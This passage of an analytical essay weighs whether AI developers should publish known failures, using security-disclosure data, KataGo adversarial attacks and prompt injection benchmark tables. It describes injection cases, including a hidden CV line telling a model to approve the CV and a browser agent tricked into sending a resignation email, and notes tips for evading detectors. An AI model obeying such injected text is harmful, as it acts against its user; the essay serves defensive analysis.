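Before deciding what to publish, a developer can also test how hard a failure is to find. It could give the product to testers who have not seen the statement and count how many find the failure in a fixed time. This would be a small version of the experiment Appel proposed for security documentation. If nine out of ten testers find the failure within a day, secrecy offers little protection, and publication would probably raise the discovery rate by about 10 percentage points at most.

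If none of the ten testers find the failure, attackers still might. Even if each tester had a 26 percent chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Real attackers may also keep trying for months. The testers should have the same access as the attackers the developer is worried about, and some should be no more skilled than an ordinary criminal. Ten experts would probably find the failure quickly, but their success would not show whether a beginner could find it without the statement.

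## Can the failure be repaired once it is public?

An attacker can exploit a published failure until someone repairs it. Cylance released a patch within three days, but the vendor that warned about packed files plans no repair. In the comparison of accidental and induced harm, a prompt repair can reduce the number of attacks per attacker from ten to two.

The best measurements of what happens after publication come from ordinary software, where vendors can usually make a repair.

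### Attacks before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study, first published in 2012, that looked for such attacks in records from 11 million Windows computers. The computers' owners used Symantec security software and had agreed to share data.

For each publicly known flaw, the researchers looked up the malware that exploited it and used Symantec's antivirus records to identify the malicious files. They then searched the computers' download histories for the first appearance of each file. If any of the files had appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they counted a zero-day attack.

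Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were disclosed. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to about 100,000.

Secrecy had therefore kept these flaws from most attackers, though not all. The size of the increase is less certain, because Bilge and Dumitras counted distinct malicious files, not victims, and criminals can turn one program into many files by repacking it. The researchers doubt that repacking alone explains the increase, and think other malware authors reused attacks that had already worked. A limitation statement may describe a failure that nobody has exploited yet, so it gives criminals less to copy.

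Attackers also respond quickly to flaws that are new to them. Of the other vulnerabilities the study followed, 42 percent were exploited in the field within 30 days of disclosure.

Buyers of secret exploits seem to expect vendors to repair the flaws. Bilge and Dumitras cite anecdotal evidence that some buyers pay in instalments, which stop if the vendor releases a patch. On those terms, a failure that nobody can repair would be worth more than one that a vendor could soon patch.

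### Does publicity hurry the vendor?

Supporters of immediate publication accept that it will increase attacks, and count on the added attacks to make vendors patch faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) by comparing how long vendors took to patch flaws with and without public disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

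The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long flaws remained unpatched, using data from the same researchers for 2001 to 2003. Its author thought the curves contradicted the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The statistical estimate is better evidence, because a simple plot cannot separate the effect of publicity from other differences between the two groups, such as how serious the flaws were.

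A vulnerability can remain dangerous after a patch is released. Bilge and Dumitras count it as a threat until the last affected computer has the patch, and they cite earlier research finding that attackers kept exploiting many vulnerabilities after patches were available.

Public pressure also leads to a repair only if the vendor knows how to make one. If a company has tried to remove a failure from its AI model and could not, bad publicity may lead it to withdraw the model or spend more on research, but the company still won't have a fix.

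### Less time to patch

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch exists. The security firm Mandiant's estimate of the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 average at minus 7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released.

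These figures measure time from the patch, not from the disclosure, and the average also falls when attackers find more flaws themselves. The figures therefore do not show that attackers read disclosures faster than they used to.

Rapid7 (2026), which sells security products, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Attackers often began exploiting flaws within days of disclosure. The median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities also fell.

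AI tools may shorten these times further, but Kutscher does not blame them for the breaches of 2025. In Mandiant's investigations, most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and systemic failures.

This could change. Anthropic says one of its unreleased models found flaws in five widely used platforms and built working attacks from them in laboratory tests, according to Root.cz's Czech news report *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*. The work on Chrome alone led to 62 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, all of high or critical severity. Anthropic told the manufacturers before publishing and says fixes are available. The results are the company's own, with no independent replication mentioned in the report.

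Tools like this make secrecy less useful, because more attackers could find a flaw on their own. They can also help the vendor find the flaw first and patch it. But an AI developer gains much less from finding a failure first if it cannot remove that failure from its model.

### Why a learned failure differs from a coding error

Many websites once had a flaw called SQL injection. An attacker typed a database command into a form field, such as the one for a name, and the website's database carried it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types only as text, so the repair also stops injection attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

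Prompt injection looks similar, because here too a system mistakes someone else's text for an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues that the resemblance is dangerous. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary between instructions and material for programmers to enforce. They can mark the outside material or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make the mistake less likely.

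Other learned failures have the same problem. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check the correction, but no single line makes a detector miss crouching people. The detector's behaviour comes from a very large number of values that training adjusted together, and engineers usually try to change it by training it on more examples. They then have to test whether the change worked, and no set of tests covers every pose and every kind of light.

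Retraining can also change behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, 2026, compares the model with Opus 5 in long conversations about harmful subjects. The newer model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Two versions of a model differ in many ways, so this does not prove that one change caused the other, but a deployer cannot assume that an update only removes weaknesses.

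A company that hosts its own model can replace it for everyone at once. If people have downloaded the model, the company can release a better version but cannot recall the old one, and some users will have built products on it. Attackers may still be able to exploit a published weakness in the old copies long after the company has fixed it in the new version.

Even a complete remedy for a software flaw can take years to spread, which limits the contrast with AI systems. SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years, and by David C's account the attacks peaked in about 2010. Websites adopted better practices only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

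### A Go program that kept losing

Experiments with the board game Go tested whether developers could remove a learned failure after it became public. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to defeat KataGo, a freely available Go program. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

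The attacking program had learned to beat the Go program KataGo by steering games into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, although even amateurs could beat the attacking program itself. A strong human player then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The method also worked against other leading Go programs, though the attacking program had never trained against them.

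KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions built to show the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

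Some of the defences worked well against known attacks but failed against attackers that could practise on the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, so retraining had left a similar weakness in place.

These results do not rule out a working defence, and an attacker without the skill or computing power to train a new program would have found the defended versions much harder to beat. But KataGo's developers had advantages that chatbot developers rarely have. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and they knew exactly which weakness they were trying to repair.

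### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is now the best-known AI failure that developers have published but have not been able to remove. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate it the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Two weeks after his article, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an AI agent that operates a web browser for its user. In it, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

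OpenAI tries to find new attacks before criminals do. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent and let it rehearse each attempt in a simulation that showed how the agent had reasoned. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's own attacker an advantage. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found and gave all users the new version.

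The procedure resembles the repeated rounds of attack and retraining that failed to protect KataGo. OpenAI does not claim any round will be the last. Because OpenAI controls the agent, it can keep releasing new versions, and an attack that worked one month may fail the next.

Published success rates suggest that such efforts can achieve a lot. The rates also differ greatly between products that use the same model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gave separate figures for a restricted coding tool and an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat also reported on the card for Opus 4.8, The Decoder reported the result for Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

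| Model and date of results | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding tool, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen-operating agent, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen-operating agent, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen-operating agent, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
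| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent, before safeguards | about 31% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions typed into the chat | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions hidden in other content | 3.77% |

These attacks posed little risk to a company that used Opus 4.6 only in the coding tool, but a serious risk to one that let it operate a computer. An average over both products would have misled both companies. An attacker can also use the separate figures to choose which product to target, but could probably guess without them that an agent with more freedom is easier to misdirect.

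The figures for the screen-operating agent show that repeating an attack helps only up to a point. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, about 86 percent of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts (1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86). The actual rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts. Attacks on some test cases evidently failed every time, so success depended on the task as well as on persistence.

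A rate of zero also calls for some caution. If attacks really succeeded 2.3 percent of the time, a test of 129 random cases would still find no successful attacks about one time in 20. Attackers also choose and adapt their cases, which a fixed set of scenarios may not reflect. Anthropic says its newer model, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Opus 5 in every prompt injection test it reports, but it also found the new model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

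Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test with hidden instructions, Sol was the most vulnerable of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a different test, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0 percent of cases against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna. A deployer who chose Luna because of the first test might therefore be more exposed to the attacks used in the second.

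The gap between developers is even wider. The security firm Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance that at least some of 15 attacks would compromise a model ranged from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones, and nobody can recall their old copies.

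Schneier concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. For a deployer, this means the failure will probably never disappear, but the risk in a particular product can fall far enough to make the product usable.

### When nobody can repair the failure

Even if the developer cannot repair a failure, the deployer can stop an attack by restricting what the system does, adding a check, or switching it off. The lack of a repair is therefore not enough reason for the developer to keep quiet about the failure.

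One of David C's examples is a recruitment system that asks a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. A recruiter who knows this can happen might use the score only to sort the applications and have a person read each CV before offering interviews. The model would still be vulnerable, but the hidden line would no longer be enough to get an interview.

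He recommends this kind of protection for language models in general. Ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement, should limit what the model can do. For instance, a model that reads emails from strangers should have access only to tools that a stranger could use. Deployers should also keep records of failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

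A deployer can take all of these steps without knowing the text of any successful attack. The text would not help much, since David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, which attackers can reword endlessly. The general limitation is therefore worth publishing even though nobody can remove it, while the exact wording of an attack mostly helps attackers.

OpenAI's article roughly follows this division. OpenAI says that prompt injection will persist and advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, check its requests for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks. OpenAI also describes the resignation letter attack, but it had already used that attack to strengthen the agent.

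Hall and colleagues note that security researchers generally expect a paper about an attack to also offer a way to reduce the danger, or some other insight. A developer could apply the same standard to a failure it cannot repair by stating what deployers should do about it. The line about packed files would be more useful if it included guidance for buyers on how to handle such files.

Publication is especially important for models that people have downloaded. The developer cannot repair those copies, and a public warning may be the only way to reach the people who use them.

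The case for secrecy is stronger when deployers can do nothing with the information, or when a precaution would cost more than the attacks. It is also stronger when too few of them would act. Suppose attackers who found a failure by themselves would carry out 5 successful attacks a month on a product that stays in service for three years, or 180 in all. Publication raises the number of attempts to 20 a month. All of them succeed in the first month, and after that they fail against every deployer who has added a check. If a share s of the deployers do so, the total is

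20 + 35 × 20 × (1 − s)

With these invented numbers, publication reduces successful attacks only if more than 77 percent of deployers add the check. If half of them do, there are 370 successful attacks, about twice as many as under secrecy. The required share would be higher if attackers switched to deployers who hadn't added the check, and lower if the warning also prevented accidental failures.

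## Do honest users act on limitation statements?

A limitation statement prevents accidental failures only if somebody acts on it. In the earlier comparison of harms, users avoided 20 percent of the failures the statement described, and publishing it was worthwhile. If they had avoided fewer than 10 percent, the added attacks would have done more harm than the statement prevented.

To avoid a failure, a user has to read the limitation statement, recognise the condition it describes when it arises, and respond correctly. If half of the users who reach each step succeed at it, users avoid 12.5 percent of the failures. If a third do, they avoid less than 4 percent. An attacker is less likely to overlook the condition because they are looking for it.

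### How often developers state limitations

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a model card, and 17.4 percent of the cards had a section on limitations, so only about one model in 13 had such a section. Popular models were better documented. Models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, and 39 percent of the top 100 cards covered limitations. A program identified the sections by keywords, so it may have missed some limitations that developers described in other terms.

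Not every card with a limitations section named a failure condition. About 30 percent of these sections discussed weaknesses in the data, and 27 percent discussed weaknesses in the model, such as a maximum text length. Others contained disclaimers, for example that a model was "not intended for production". Of the sections on uses, 8.1 percent mentioned improper or excluded uses.

Developers may leave out the sections on limitations and uses because they are difficult to write. In an internal Hugging Face study, users found these sections the hardest. Appel adds that the people responsible for documentation are often not experts in machine learning.

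Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation affects behaviour. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' weekly downloads before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. People apparently noticed the cards, but download counts do not show whether anyone avoided a failure. A card can cause more accidental failures if it attracts new users who ignore its warnings.

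*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent broad measure of disclosure, but it covers fewer companies and does not count limitation statements separately. It scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, added companies, and merged the limitations category into a broader one for risks. They also gathered the information on six companies themselves because those companies had not submitted reports. The index therefore shows that large developers vary greatly in openness, but it does not show whether they now state more or fewer limitations than in 2024.

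O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that companies have also dropped medical disclaimers from their chatbots. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher he interviewed, thinks this will make people worry less about false medical advice and use the products more. Dropping the disclaimers matters less if users were already ignoring them.

### General warnings

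The best-known warning on a chatbot is probably that it can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. They then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their answer. One group saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the other did not.

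Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it. The warning could not have lowered their reliance on the advice by much, because they already gave it about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Because the cases were ambiguous, rejecting the advice did not necessarily avoid an error.

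A warning can also make people reject good advice along with the bad. In an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic or estimation questions, received advice from a language model, and answered again. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at choosing when to rely on the model. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice.

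Users who rely less on an AI system after reading a disclaimer can make more errors. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its users follow it every time. After reading a disclaimer, they reject its advice on 20 questions at random and answer those themselves, getting half of them right. They now have 64 correct answers from the system and 10 of their own, for a total of 74, which is six fewer than before.

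Even long training in the limits of AI may leave people vulnerable to its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into those suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course may still have helped, but all the physicians had taken it, so the trial could not measure its effect.

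*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false information from AI systems and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. One of those studies, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), tried to lower people's trust in AI before they read false information from it. According to the review, the participants became more sceptical of AI in general, but the particular falsehoods influenced them as much as before.

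The review separates scepticism, checking and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong.

### Telling people where the system fails

More specific warnings look more promising, but the evidence is thin. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images, and identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI system's answers, and a third also saw a description of how accurate the system was on certain kinds of item.

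Each participant labelled 30 items. The researchers told those with AI help at the start that the system was 90 percent accurate, but had fixed its answers in advance so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items of one difficult type, and 1 of 5 of another. In the review task, the difficult types were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When a difficult item appeared, the third group of participants saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

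| Task | Change in overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | Did descriptions help on the difficult items, compared with AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Between 6 and 22 points higher | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Between 0 and 16 points higher | Yes, for one of the two groups |

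The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. They compare people who had both the AI system and the descriptions with people who had neither, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the descriptions alone. Adding the descriptions to the AI system did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the tasks.

The descriptions clearly helped people correct the system only when it confused two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the system's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage. Blanchard and colleagues overstate this result when they say the experiment showed better error checking across all three tasks.

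The most instructive failure was on the reviews. Each review was either genuine or fake, so when the system was right only 20 percent of the time, choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80 percent of the time. Participants would have got 22 of 30 right by always following the system, and 26 by following it on ordinary reviews and reversing its answer on both difficult groups. Even with the descriptions, they averaged fewer than 22. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions did not make it clear enough what to do.

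A fraudster could use the same information more easily. If a travel site announced that its detector was usually wrong about reviews with more than three exclamation marks, someone writing fake reviews could add a few. This would work only if the detector usually passed such fakes as genuine, but the fraudster could find that out by posting some. Honest readers in the experiment who were told the same fact did not judge these reviews measurably more accurately.

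The description was easier to use in the experiment than it would be in a model card, because it appeared beside the item it concerned and nobody had to look it up or remember it. But the participants were not experts and faced no consequences for mistakes, so a doctor with a patient might take more care.

### Drivers who expect too much

Driver-assistance systems are an everyday example of AI with published limitations. In its owner's manuals, Tesla tells drivers to stay fully attentive and says that bright light and poor visibility can interfere with the cameras. It also warns that, especially above 50 miles per hour, the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle that is revealed when the car in front moves out of the lane. This last warning describes a situation that a driver can recognise and implies how to respond.

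The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and published its findings in April 2024. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In at least 13 fatal crashes, foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

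These figures show that a detailed warning did not keep every driver attentive. They do not rule out that the manuals helped some drivers, since those who heeded a warning and braked in time do not appear in crash records. The figures also do not show how many of the drivers who crashed had read the manual. NHTSA put much of the blame on the car's weak checks on driver attention. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts, but after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether those changes were enough.

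Experience may partly explain why drivers expect too much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. People used the tool less when they had seen more errors. If drivers respond in the same way, hundreds of journeys without a failure will encourage them to rely on the system, whatever the manual says. Written warnings are most necessary for rare failures because users seldom see those failures themselves, but for the same reason users have the least cause to believe those warnings.

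The manual probably gives an attacker little help. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could leave an obstacle on a fast road without knowing anything about Autopilot, and the obstacle would endanger other cars too.

### Readers who can act for others

A deployer who acts on a limitation statement once can protect many users who never read it. For example, if a malware detector has a stated limitation on packed files, a company that buys it can set its mail server to send every packed file to a sandbox, without its employees needing to know what packing is.

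Deployers who act on a limitation statement can greatly increase the share of failures avoided. Suppose that deployers responsible for 30 percent of a system's use add an automatic check, and that it stops 90 percent of the failures in that use. They avoid 27 percent of all failures even if every other reader ignores the statement. That is more than the 20 percent assumed in the harm comparison.

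Deployers also have a legal reason to act. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. A company with a similar chatbot cannot count on a disclaimer to protect it, so it has reason to find out which subjects the chatbot gets wrong and send questions about them to staff.

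However, people with professional duties sometimes ignore well-known limitations. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had invented. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 cases involving invented material by May 2026. The database does not show how many lawyers checked their citations and avoided the problem. A law firm can avoid relying on each lawyer to remember the warning by requiring someone to look up every citation before filing.

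The experiments described here studied individuals, so the evidence that deployers respond better is indirect. Wan and colleagues found that developers selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than other developers. Business customers may demand better documentation because they use it, but the index did not test this explanation.

Outside researchers and regulators can use a limitation statement even when users and deployers ignore it. A researcher can test whether a failure is worse than the developer admits, and a regulator can compare the statement with the advertising. Blanchard and colleagues mention a US Federal Trade Commission case against Evolv, which sold an AI security scanner as a weapons detector. By their summary, the scanner failed to detect handguns, and Evolv removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. An unedited report would have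 been useful to the regulator even if nobody walking through the scanner had read it. A regulator may be able to get such a report confidentially, but most outside researchers depend on what the developer publishes.

### What users need to know

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of failures be actionable, simple and significant. A significant description covers only failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings when they see too many. They drew these principles from earlier research and did not test them separately, but the review task shows what can happen when people do not know how to respond.

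A useful warning therefore names a condition that the reader can recognise and tells the reader what to do.

For three systems, the table compares what such a warning would tell an honest user with what else an attacker would need:

| System | What an honest user needs | What else an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of AI-written text | "Do not use the score for texts under 1,000 characters." | Nothing, if a short text is acceptable |
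| Detector of fake reviews | "Have a person check reviews with more than three exclamation marks." | Whether the detector passes fakes of this kind as genuine |
| Malware detector | "Run packed files in a sandbox first." | A packer that gets past the detector |

In the first two cases, an attacker can get most of the method from the instruction to users. The instruction can still be worth publishing if deployers follow it. For example, if a teacher refuses to score short texts, a cheat has no reason to write one, unless they only want to avoid being scored.

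The malware warning gives away less, because it leaves out the names of the packers that work.

Writers of limitation statements can also consider how often a condition arises without an attacker. Workers behind a wheel loader crouch every day but are unlikely to carry a patterned sheet, so a warning to them can mention crouching and leave out the sheet. A deployer that expects attacks needs more information. For example, a bank may need to know that a mask can fool its face recognition system, even though honest customers never wear one, so that it can require a second proof of identity.

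Warnings inside the product are easier to act on than those in a separate document, because the user sees them when they apply. A malware detector could display "This file is packed, so the result is unreliable" beside the result. But a criminal with a subscription could submit files and learn from the message which ones the detector could not read. The developer could reduce this risk by having the product send such files to a sandbox automatically, which would also protect users who ignore messages.
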